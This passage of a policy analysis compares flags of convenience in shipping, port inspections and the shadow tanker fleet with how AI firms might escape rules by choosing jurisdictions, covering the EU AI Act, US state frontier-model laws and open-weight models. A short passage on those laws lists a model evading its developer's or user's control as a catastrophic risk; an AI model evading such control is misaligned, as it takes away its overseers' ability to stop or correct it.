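Shipping is a harder test for separate tiers than electronics because shipowners can choose which country's rules their ships must follow, which should make it easier for lax standards to spread. Many owners register their ships in a country they have no real link to, often for lower costs or lighter rules. Critics call this sailing under a flag of convenience.

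### How a ship gets its nationality

No state governs the high seas, so every merchant ship must register with a country and fly its flag. That country's laws on safety, labour and pollution apply to the ship wherever it sails. A traditional registry takes only ships owned by people or companies from that country. International law calls for a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but lawyers disagree about what the phrase means. According to Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations*, no binding international framework governs registration.

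An open registry lets foreign owners pay to register ships under its country's flag. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, gives the example of a Greek company's ship that becomes legally Liberian without having a Liberian crew or ever visiting Liberia. The owner must also meet a few conditions, such as a limit on the ship's age. In return, the owner may get lower taxes, cheaper crews, lighter rules and a way to hide who owns the ship. Companies in the United States manage the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

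American owners began moving ships to Panama in 1919. New US laws had limited sailors' hours, set lifeboat standards and required regular inspections, and owners could pay much lower wages under Panama's flag. During Prohibition, passenger ships under that flag could also serve alcohol. Liberia opened its registry in 1948, when owners were losing interest in Panama, partly because of higher fees and more regulation. Within about 20 years Liberia had the largest registered fleet in the world. In 1999 the American company SeaLand was saving up to $3.5 million a year on each of its 28 foreign-flagged ships.

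### How registries could race to the bottom

Liberia's early growth fits the theory that registries compete by being lax. The full mechanism has these steps:

1. A registry collects fees from every ship but pays little when one of them spills oil on another country's coast.
2. To attract ships, it inspects them less often or demands fewer repairs.
3. Some owners switch to it and can then carry cargo more cheaply.
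4. Their competitors lose business, so they switch too.
5. Stricter registries lose fees and relax their own rules to win ships back.
6. This continues until all registries are near the lowest standard.

Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* reports that the US Federal Maritime Commission described much the same danger when it announced an inquiry into flags.

The chain can break in two places. Owners may switch registries to save tax rather than to avoid repairs, so a registry would gain little by dropping inspections. Ports, insurers or customers may also refuse ships from the laxest registries, so that step 3 no longer pays. Evidence for a race to the bottom must therefore show both why owners switch and what happens to safety afterwards.

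### Why owners changed flags

Vuillemey used United Nations data on the world fleet to measure how far open registries had spread. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union body that has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948, lists 35 of them. A broader list adds 15 other countries with open registries.

| Share of tonnage under flags of convenience | 1980 | 2019 |
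|---|---|---|
| All ships, ITF list | 30.4% | 55.1% |
| All ships, broader list | 42.2% | 75.4% |
| Oil tankers, broader list | 49.1% | 71.6% |
| Container ships, broader list | 19.6% | 82.3% |

These totals could rise without any owner changing flags, for example if countries with traditional registries built fewer ships. To check this, Vuillemey took 1,715 large merchant ships that were scrapped or sank between 2000 and 2019 and followed each one month by month from its construction. With the ship and its owner held constant, the use of flags of convenience was 12.0 to 13.3 percentage points higher in the 2010s than before 1990.

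So owners did move existing ships, though this explains only part of the increase in the table. The estimate is also not adjusted for age. Vuillemey finds that ships tend to move to laxer flags as they get older, so ageing may account for some of the 12 or 13 points.

Two further tests examined whether owners switch when they most need to save money. After adjusting for age, Vuillemey found that ships were more likely to move to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low, a statistically significant result in three of four versions of the test. The other test used ships lost at sea, because losing a ship strains a company's finances and the exact timing is mostly chance. In the three months after a loss, the company's remaining ships were more likely to change flag, including to flags of convenience. This evidence is weaker because it is significant only at the loose 10% level, and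 the move to flags of convenience is not significant on the broader list of those flags.

Both tests suggest that owners were cutting costs, but they don't show which costs. A company short of money might want cheaper sailors, lower fees or fewer repairs. Vuillemey's evidence on ownership comes closer to separating the wish to escape liability from other motives. Within the same shipping group in the same month, older, larger and single-hull ships were more likely to belong on paper to a separate company. The wish to escape liability could explain why hull type matters, since a single-hull tanker is more likely to spill oil, but tax savings alone wouldn't.

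In the three months after a port authority detained them, ships were also 1.7 percentage points more likely to change legal owner and 1.0 point more likely to change ultimate owner. Some groups apparently kept a ship with known faults but moved it into a new company. In September 2020, about 90% of the registered owners of large ships had only one ship each. If that ship causes a disaster, its legal owner may have few other assets for the victims to claim.

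Evasion is clearest at the end of a ship's life. Nearly all the ships in the sample ended up on beaches in South Asia or in other yards with poor environmental conditions. Many shipping companies avoid responsibility by selling the ship to a buyer who changes its flag just for the last voyage. Ships with these last-voyage flags made up 4.9% of scrapped ships in 2000 and 55.2% in 2019. Palau's registry held less than 0.001% of the world fleet but supplied 59.5% of the last-voyage flags in 2019.

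Palau found a specialised market among owners of worn-out ships. A registry can serve that market without attracting ordinary container ships or forcing other registries to copy it. But ship disposal is closer to a race to the bottom, because nearly all shipowners use yards with low standards.

### Inspecting ships in port

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, sank off the coast of France and caused a huge oil spill. Public anger led 14 European countries to sign the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in 1982. They agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, share the results and detain ships with serious defects. This is an access rule, which applies to any foreign ship that enters the port, wherever it is registered. An owner could still choose Liberia's flag, but that no longer kept European inspectors off the ship.

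The Paris group now has 27 active members, including Canada, after suspending Russia in 2022. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025. A detained ship cannot leave until the owner repairs it or commits to repairs, and the owner can lose its next cargo because of the delay. Members can also ban ships from their ports, usually after several detentions. They issued 19 bans that year.

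The group places each country's flag on a white, grey or black list according to its detentions over three years. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

A flag with fewer detentions than the lower limit goes on the white list, and one with more than the upper limit goes on the black list. The gap between the limits allows for chance, which matters most for flags with few inspections. Panama's 5,731 inspections gave it limits of 369 and 433, and its 338 detentions put it on the white list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, far above its upper limit of 15.

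| Flag | List | Inspections in 2025 | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | White | 364 | 1.6% |
| Malta | White | 1,225 | 2.7% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 1,657 | 3.3% |
| Liberia | White | 2,221 | 4.7% |
| Panama | White | 1,891 | 5.4% |
| Palau | Black | 146 | 14.4% |
| Comoros | Black | 89 | 23.6% |
| Cameroon | Black | 35 | 34.3% |
| All flags | | 16,474 | 4.18% |

Malta, the Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama are all major open registries on the white list. Their white-list status is only modest evidence of quality, because the list uses a 7% detention rate as its yardstick, well above the average. But their detention rates are much closer to Denmark's than to Cameroon's. From 2023 to 2025, ships from the ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections and about 20% of detentions. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so detention rates probably overstate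 how many ships in each fleet have serious defects.

A good record helps a registry commercially. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and the United Nations shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), has audited the flag's government. Owners who want few inspections therefore have a reason to avoid the laxest registries.

Private companies called classification societies also do much of the checking. Registries authorise them to survey ships and assess whether they meet technical standards. These societies differ in quality too. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors held the Norwegian-based society DNV partly responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. The figure for the Bulgarian Register of Shipping was 11 in 273, a rate nearly 30 times as high. A registry with strict rules could therefore still accept poor ships if it relied on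 a careless society.

Insurers add another check because they pay when a ship pollutes a coast or hits another vessel. If they charge more for a badly maintained ship, or refuse to cover it, the owner loses some of what it saved by registering under a lax flag. This works only if ports and customers ask for proof of insurance and can recognise a worthless certificate.

### Competition for the middle

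DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, concluded that competition among registries moves standards toward the middle rather than the bottom. Port inspections, union action and trade restrictions exclude low-standard ships from some of the benefits of world trade, so open registries have to raise their standards to keep customers. Traditional maritime states lower theirs somewhat by creating second registers, which offer owners easier terms under the national flag or a dependency's flag.

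An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a detention costs an owner $500,000 and inspectors visit the ship twice a year. The savings below are relative to the strict national registry.

| Registry | Yearly saving on crew, fees and repairs | Chance of detention per inspection | Net saving with no inspections | Net saving with two inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
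| Strict national | $0 | 2% | $0 | $0 |
| Middling open | $200,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $170,000 |
| Lax open | $300,000 | 25% | $300,000 | $70,000 |

Without inspections, the lax registry is the cheapest, as the race-to-the-bottom account predicts. With two inspections a year, the lax registry adds $230,000 in expected detention costs, and the middling registry becomes the best choice. The strict registry loses ships in both cases, so its government has a reason to offer a cheaper second register.

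In the same example, a lax registry can survive because owners whose ships never visit ports with inspections still save the most by using it. Owners then split between strict and lax registries according to where their ships trade, much as offices and bidders split over approvals.

The white list fits DeSombre's account, since the largest open registries have middling or better records. Unions have also got owners to pay an annual levy of $250 per seafarer into a union-run welfare fund, according to Lloyd's List, which still supports owners' freedom to use open registries.

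### Accidents and detentions over time

Shipping became safer while open registries grew, which suggests that they did not lower safety everywhere. *15 Years of Shipping Accidents*, a review by Butt, Johnson and colleagues for the conservation group WWF, found that accidents fell between 1997 and 2012 even though the world fleet grew. It also cites marine insurers' records showing that the share of the fleet lost had trended downward since 1980. By 2011 open registries held more than two-thirds of the world's tonnage.

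Butt and colleagues attribute the improvement in safety to better technology, such as electronic charts, and to port inspections and international cooperation. They still link accidents to poorly performing flags, older vessels, general cargo ships and rough seas. Their figures can't separate the effects of these factors, so safety might have improved even faster without flags of convenience. But the trend is evidence against a general decline in safety through 2012.

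More recent inspection results are less encouraging. The Paris detention rate fell from about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017 to 3.0% in 2019, then rose to 4.18% in 2025. The Paris group considers the rise a possible sign of falling standards, but found no single type of defect behind it. The rate for bulk carriers, which carry cargoes such as grain and ore, rose from 3.61% in 2023 to 5.38% in 2025, enough by itself to account for the overall rise over those two years.

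There is little sign that the worst flags are lowering the standards of the others. The black list shrank from 14 flags in the 2018 edition, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, to ten in the latest, while the white list went from 41 to 40. If a race to the bottom were spreading, more flags should have moved toward the black list, unless the worst ships had stopped visiting ports where inspectors could find them.

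Conditions for sailors also differ sharply between flags. Lloyd's List found that crew abandonment, in which an owner leaves sailors aboard without pay or a way home, was worst under the flags of Tanzania, Cameroon, Comoros, Palau, and St Kitts and Nevis. All five are on the Paris black list, yet four had signed the international convention that requires financial security for abandoned crews. Ratifying a convention doesn't mean enforcing it, which weakens one of Vuillemey's measures of a flag's quality, the number of maritime conventions it has ratified.

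### Tankers outside the regulated fleet

The Paris group warns that some substandard ships now pass through its members' waters without calling at their ports. Many belong to the shadow fleet, a loose name for mostly old ships with hidden owners that carry sanctioned cargo. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) explains that the fleet grew sharply after Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in December 2022. In August 2025 the shipbroker BRS estimated that it included 1,140 oil tankers, more than 18% of the world's total.

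Some of these ships sail under lax flags, while others falsely claim a flag. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* that the IMO had identified 587 ships of all kinds under false flags by November 2026, up from 529 in April. Criminals set up websites for fake registries, and some ships claim to belong to countries that don't run an international registry. Of the 529 ships counted in April, 356 had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*.

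One tanker's history shows how exclusion can push a ship from one registry to the next. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026), an opinion article by a maritime lawyer, traces a tanker now called *Phoenix*. It has flown the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, St Kitts and Nevis, Mongolia, Gabon and Djibouti, and has falsely claimed Benin's. French commandos boarded it in 2025, and by January 2026 it was under the Russian flag.

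When Western governments pressured permissive registries, the registries dropped many sanctioned ships. A ship without a valid flag can be boarded, because the law of the sea lets warships board a vessel on the high seas if there is reasonable suspicion that it has no nationality. Russia offers these ships genuine registration, state-backed insurance and sometimes a naval escort. The article reports that 69 tankers, including *Phoenix*, had switched to the Russian flag in eight months.

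FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Now Sails Under Its Own Flag* (2026) reports the same shift. It counts 50 Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivering Russian oil in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, and says the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 120 to 48. That drop doesn't necessarily contradict the IMO's rising total, which covers every type of ship and cargo.

These ships still have plenty of customers. FleetLeaks estimates that sanctioned tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026. By April 2026, the European Union had listed 632 vessels, which cuts them off from European ports, insurance, finance, fuel suppliers and tugs. But a ship that only takes oil from Russia to China, a route *Phoenix* later worked, needs few of these.

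Authorities who can board a ship can't always stop it. In November 2026 European forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean and confirmed that its flag was false, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). A shipping database listed no liability insurer for it. The tanker was soon sailing west past Algeria.

Owners who pay for good ships in the regulated fleet still face some risk from uninsured tankers, which can collide with insured ones or pollute the coasts of countries they never trade with. The Atlantic Council also describes how the shadow tanker *Eagle S* struck four data cables and a power link in the Gulf of Finland in December 2024.

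But there is no clear sign that ordinary tankers have become less safe in response. In the Paris ports, the detention rate for oil tankers was 3.05% in 2023, 2.38% in 2024 and 2.68% in 2025, below the average for all ships each year. This may be partly because the worst tankers have left for the shadow fleet, which would lower the detention rate even if no owner had improved a ship.

The shadow fleet is therefore good evidence that a low tier can persist beside a better one, even when the low tier handles a large share of one trade. It is weaker evidence about a race to cut costs, because sanctions created much of the demand for the fleet. Keeping these tankers out of reputable ports probably protects standards there, but it also gives their owners less reason to maintain the ships.

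### Whether the two accounts conflict

Vuillemey and DeSombre mostly measure different things. Vuillemey uses data to show that owners moved to open registries, and gives good reasons to think they wanted to cut costs and avoid responsibility. DeSombre studies the standards that registries adopt once ports and unions respond. Both findings can be true at once, as in the invented example, where the strict registry loses ships while the remaining competitors settle on intermediate standards.

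The sources disagree about what a flag of convenience is. Vuillemey describes flag-of-convenience countries as selling their flag without verifying that ships meet international standards. That fits some small registries, but it fits the Marshall Islands poorly, because its ships have a lower detention rate than average. The total share of open registries can therefore rise without a rise in the share of the worst ones.

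Vuillemey's case is strongest on liability and disposal, which port inspectors can't easily check. Standards have held up better for equipment that inspectors can see. An inspector can test a fire door during a visit, but can't ensure that a one-ship company can pay for an oil spill or control which beach the ship is scrapped on ten years later.

For safety at sea, the evidence moderately favours separate tiers over a race to the bottom. Most of the regulated fleet has converged on a middling standard, while a separate group of ships is much worse. But the better tier depends heavily on compulsory rules, as it does with brokers' automatic checks on trades. The shipping evidence gives little reason to expect that owners would have kept the same standards without port inspections.

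### Where ships differ from agents

Ports can enforce these rules partly because ships are hard to hide and relatively few, with 95,402 in the world fleet in 2019. Large merchant ships have an IMO number that stays the same when the name, owner or flag changes, so investigators can follow a tanker like *Phoenix* through nine names. An agent has no such number unless its developer or user gives it one. Anyone with an open-weight model can make thousands of copies and change them all in an afternoon.

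A ship under a flag of convenience still has to bring its cargo to a port, where officials can board and detain it. An AI agent can run on a server in one country and work for an office in another without being inspected. Cloud companies, app stores and payment services could check some agents, but a buyer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may avoid the cloud companies and app stores. Whether a government can still bind AI sellers with access rules depends on what it can withhold from them.

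Inspections of AI agents would also go out of date faster. A ship with sound fire doors in March will probably still have them in April, whereas an overnight update to an agent's base model could change how the agent responds to a stop command. A three-year record like the Paris group's would be a poor guide to a product that changes every few weeks.

The outlook is better for AI agents because their buyers have more at stake. A company that sends a container by sea may never learn which flag the ship flies, and it usually loses little if the crew goes unpaid or the ship ends up on a beach. An office that uses an agent has its own files to protect, so it may ask for control over the agent even where no inspector requires it.

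## Checking whether AI firms can escape rules by choosing a jurisdiction

Governments can detain a ship in port, but they can't do the same to an AI agent, so their strongest leverage over a foreign seller is access to local customers.

### Four things a firm can move

An AI firm can choose different jurisdictions for its legal seat, training, servers and customers. For example, it could register in Singapore, train its model in Texas, run it on servers in Norway and sell agents to offices in France. Whether it can escape a rule by moving depends on which of these locations triggers the rule.

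| What the firm moves | Example of a rule that depends on it | What the firm gives up by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Company law | Filing fees and legal costs |
| Training | Copyright rules on training data | Some choice of staff and data centres |
| Servers | A law that covers only data processed inside the country | Some speed and its old hosting contracts |
| Customers | An access rule | All its revenue from that market |

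A rule of origin applies because of where a firm or its product comes from. The firm can escape it by moving its headquarters, model training or servers, and still keep every customer. An access rule applies to any firm that sells into the market, so a firm can escape it only by no longer selling there.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how firms might legally avoid AI rules, describes a lawsuit against Google under an Illinois law on biometric data. Google argued that the law didn't apply because everything had happened on remote servers. The court looked at where the users were and refused to dismiss the case, since Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

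The European Union's AI Act is mostly an access rule. It covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems ("deployers" in the Act) and foreign firms whose systems produce output for use in the EU. The company in Singapore has to comply because its customers are in France. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

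The closest the Act comes to regulating control features is requiring high-risk systems, such as some used in education, to have tools for human oversight. That requirement doesn't apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Even then, an assistant that only tidies a shared drive probably won't count as high-risk, so its buyer will still depend on what sellers choose to offer.

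### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations). The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| State | Law takes effect | Some of the duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
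| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours and pay for a yearly independent audit |

Neither of the other two states required audits when Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

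New York's law is an example of an access rule. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that being based elsewhere doesn't exempt a company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* says a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file.

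The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for a developer that barely counts as large. Some filing failures cost $1,000 a day. A developer could pay these fines out of a few days' income, whereas a detained ship earns nothing until it sails. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that when New York opened its registration site, a spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

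These laws also deal with much larger accidents than a deleted client contract. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One listed cause is a model that evades its developer's or user's control, so the laws may lead developers to train base models that are easier to stop. But the laws don't require an office agent to have an approval step or a log.

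### Whether federal law has displaced them

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a larger bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. The order can't repeal them, but it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

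The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House, would originally have barred states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is now rewriting it to set a national minimum standard. That version would override only weaker state laws, so states could keep stricter rules.

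Federal pressure has already had some effect without a statute. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill, which later died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The privacy group EPIC complains that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

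Rules weakened in Colorado and never arrived in Utah because of lawsuits and a letter from Washington, rather than competition between states for AI companies. An agreement among states not to undercut each other wouldn't have prevented either outcome.

### The case that firms will shop for lax rules

Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar, compared AI with offshore finance before any of these laws existed. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, describes an invented firm that wants to sell election misinformation its own country forbids. A Bermuda holding company uses a Brazilian data centre to run an algorithm licensed from Ireland, and the profits go to Guernsey. Nussbaum argues that AI companies should find it easier to escape rules than shipowners, who can do so even though ships are large and easy to track. He doubts that US states would do any better than countries, because states already compete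 to attract companies, trusts and wealthy residents.

The comparison fits sellers who want to hide. A money launderer benefits from a chain of companies that nobody can trace, and a firm selling misinformation might too. A company selling office assistants needs customers to find it, trust it and pay it every month, which makes it much easier to regulate. Nussbaum's forecast about the states has also done poorly so far. New York rewrote its law before it took effect, bringing it closer to California's but keeping a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois then added audits.

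*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to countries that don't require them. It names no developer that has done so. Marwala proposes an access rule that would require developers to have auditable records of a model's training and testing before they could sell it.

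Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat the problem as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates it, and a company that finds the result too costly can leave the jurisdiction. Companies can also play governments against each other, because governments compete for investment.

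Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, even though this looks like the start of a race to the bottom. They predict that countries will keep their own rules on the issues they care about most and cooperate where they benefit from it. A French office and a Texan one would then buy agents under different rules, which would amount to separate tiers by country. However, the researchers see a risk that companies will persuade many governments to adopt the same weak rules.

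Yew and colleagues looked for ways around the AI Act that would follow its wording and defeat its purpose. Some of their suggestions concern location, and others depend on the label a firm gives its product:

- A firm trains its model outside the EU, where it is unclear whether EU copyright law applies.
- A person outside the EU reads the system's output and makes the decision, so the firm can argue that nobody in the EU used the output itself.
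- A firm presents a system for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.
- A firm describes commercial work as research, which the Act exempts.

They also suggest that a firm could add a human reviewer and claim that the product is no longer autonomous enough to count as an AI system. This is a problem for anyone who wants controllable agents, because the reviewer would look just like an approval step. If the reviewer accepts whatever the system proposes, as people often do, the firm has fewer legal duties and only a nominal control feature.

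Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little documentation of real avoidance. They rely instead on older cases, such as Chrysler's 2001 minicruiser, which the company designed to qualify as a light truck and so meet easier environmental rules. The AI Act's drafters anticipated some of these moves and explained in a recital that, to prevent circumvention, the Act covers output used in the EU.

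### What firms have done and what they have threatened

Companies have often responded to rules by withholding products. Nussbaum mentions that OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, delayed or skipped European launches of their latest AI models. Before the current AI market, Google left China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

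In these cases, the rules still determined what the companies could sell to European buyers, who had to wait for a product or do without it. An office in a strict market may therefore have fewer agents to choose from but no less control over the ones it buys.

The clearest case of moving something else involves chips. US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent computing power on the same chips in data centres abroad. This regulatory arbitrage worked because the export rules depended on where the chips were. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against it on November 16, 2026. The export rules had a military and economic purpose, however, so the case gives no direct evidence that developers move their computing to escape safety rules.

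AI firms threaten to leave jurisdictions more often than they leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, but OpenAI still sells there. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of a technology trade group warned that some services might withdraw from US states where compliance becomes too difficult. He was arguing for a single national standard at the time, and such a warning doesn't commit any company to leaving.

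Firms could still be avoiding rules in ways that go unreported. A firm that trains abroad to avoid copyright claims has no reason to announce it, and a product never offered in Europe leaves little public record. The lack of documented cases is therefore only modest evidence that relocation is rare, especially since most of the rules are so new.

### Two readings of Delaware

More than half of large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, though few have their headquarters there. Company law is a rule of origin, which means a firm follows the law of the state where it is incorporated. A firm that operates entirely in Texas can therefore choose Delaware's law, and Delaware earns fees from it. Lawyers have argued for fifty years about whether competition between states for these fees makes company law worse.

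William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in 1974 that letting companies choose where to incorporate weakens the rules that protect shareholders. Managers make the choice, and shareholders bear the consequences. Delaware therefore attracts companies by favouring managers, and other states copy it to avoid losing theirs. Cary wanted federal minimum standards to stop what he called a race for the bottom.

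Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that if Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would notice and pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising money would then cost those companies more, and someone could profit by buying one cheaply and moving it to a state with better law. Competition between states should therefore improve company law, because choosing a state with bad law would hurt the managers who chose it.

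Both accept that companies choose Delaware and that Delaware competes for them. They disagree about whether the people who bear the harm can foresee it and make the company pay for it. For AI agents, the answer depends on the type of harm. An office that may lose its own files resembles Winter's investor, provided it can tell a good approval step from a bad one. The customers whose records an agent leaks usually had no say in choosing the agent or its seller, so they can't demand a lower price.

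If AI firms could choose their law as freely as companies choose Delaware's, competition might produce decent rules about deleting a buyer's files but poor ones about leaking other people's data. Access rules remove most of that freedom. They don't determine whether firms will also follow a strict market's rules in other markets.

### One product or two

Strict rules can spread without any agreement between governments. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in the 1990s. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its tougher emission limits, and other states and the federal government later adopted similar ones. Companies that already meet a strict standard have less reason to oppose it elsewhere, and may want their competitors to have to meet it too.

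In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a related process, the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread without other governments copying them. A company may apply the EU's standard worldwide because making several versions would cost more. This requires a market too big to abandon and a regulator able to enforce rules that are stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also protect people who won't move away, such as consumers, and the product must be difficult to split into versions. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them, but they doubt that AI will follow the same pattern.

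The cost of a second version matters most for control features. Suppose a seller earns S a year in a strict market before paying F to comply. Elsewhere it can sell the same strict version, which loses it E a year in those markets, or maintain a laxer version at a cost of V. It stays in the strict market if

S > F + min(E, V)

and it sells the strict version everywhere if E is smaller than V. The table sets F at €400,000, which Yew and colleagues cite as a high estimate of what it costs to bring a system into line with the AI Act. The other figures are invented.

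| Seller | S | E | Best choice if V is €600,000 | Best choice if V is €50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller of office agents | €5 million | €200,000 | Strict version everywhere | Two versions |
| Large seller of bidding agents | €5 million | €3 million | Two versions | Two versions |
| Small seller of office agents | €500,000 | €200,000 | Leaves the strict market | Two versions |

An approval step is often a setting, so V is low. A European rule requiring approvals would then do little for offices in other countries, but sellers could comply at little cost and would have less reason to leave. This makes separate tiers more likely than a race to the bottom.

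Training is harder to vary by market, because a developer that makes its base model easier to stop for one market will probably use that model in others. A published safety framework can't be limited to one market, because anyone can read it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have become a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models sell throughout the country. That is plausible for frameworks and incident reports, though two of the laws had not yet taken effect when the firm wrote.

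### Governments that lower their own rules

A government can also relax its rules because it fears falling behind another country, even if no firm moves. Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. If a government acts on this belief, every office in the country could lose its legal protection, including those with no foreign competitors.

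Abiri argues that deregulation doesn't achieve what its supporters want. A lead gained this way wouldn't last, since the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Well-designed rules don't necessarily slow companies down, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Weaker oversight would also make cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely, which would harm national security.

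The point about short-lived leads is the strongest, although even a few months might matter to a government that expects AI to help build better AI. The claim that regulation encourages innovation has weaker support. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research is on environmental regulation, where the technology usually changes more slowly.

Even if Abiri is right on every point, governments may keep cutting rules for no benefit. The article describes US pressure on allies to deregulate and Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties fits this account, but it could also reflect delays in writing the technical standards that companies need to comply. Over the same period, New York and Illinois added rules despite White House opposition. Governments have moved in both directions, which doesn't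 look like a general race to the bottom.

### Models without a seller

A market-access rule works only if regulators have a firm they can fine or shut out. The developer of an open-weight model can publish it once, from anywhere. Offices in a strict market can then download it without signing a contract, paying or dealing with a local branch, so the developer has no sales there to lose.

In January 2026, before New York amended its frontier AI law, Eden's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) pointed out that the state's attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. Firms that only host, use or build on someone else's model don't count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York office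 could therefore buy an agent built on the Chinese developer's model from a New York seller without anyone in the state having to publish a safety framework for that model.

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones, and waives some duties for openly published models unless they pose systemic risk. Yew and colleagues worry that firms will use these exemptions while withholding what others would need to use a model safely, such as its safety filters. But the Act also places duties on deployers. Once the high-risk rules apply, a French school that uses an open-weight agent to grade exams will have to follow them even if nobody can find the developer. Authorities would then have to supervise thousands of deployers, most of whom know much less about the model than its developer.

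Regulators could also enforce rules through cloud companies, because large models need a lot of computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies check who their customers are, keep records of very large jobs and cut off customers who break the rules. They think cloud companies could probably recognise a large training run from data they mostly collect already. Without seeing a customer's code, though, the companies couldn't tell whether the customer had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues add that many countries would have to take part, or the work would move to those that didn't, as it did when Chinese developers rented chips abroad.

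The importance of these enforcement gaps depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The gaps matter less for controls built around the model, such as spending caps, than for the developer's own testing and training, which an office can't supply.

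## Checking whether buyers can verify that an agent is controllable

Few laws require an office agent to have an approval step or a log, so most buyers have to judge for themselves whether a seller's control features work. If they can't tell, sellers have little reason to pay for features that work, no matter how many buyers want them.

### How hidden quality empties a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this problem using the example of used cars. The owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons.

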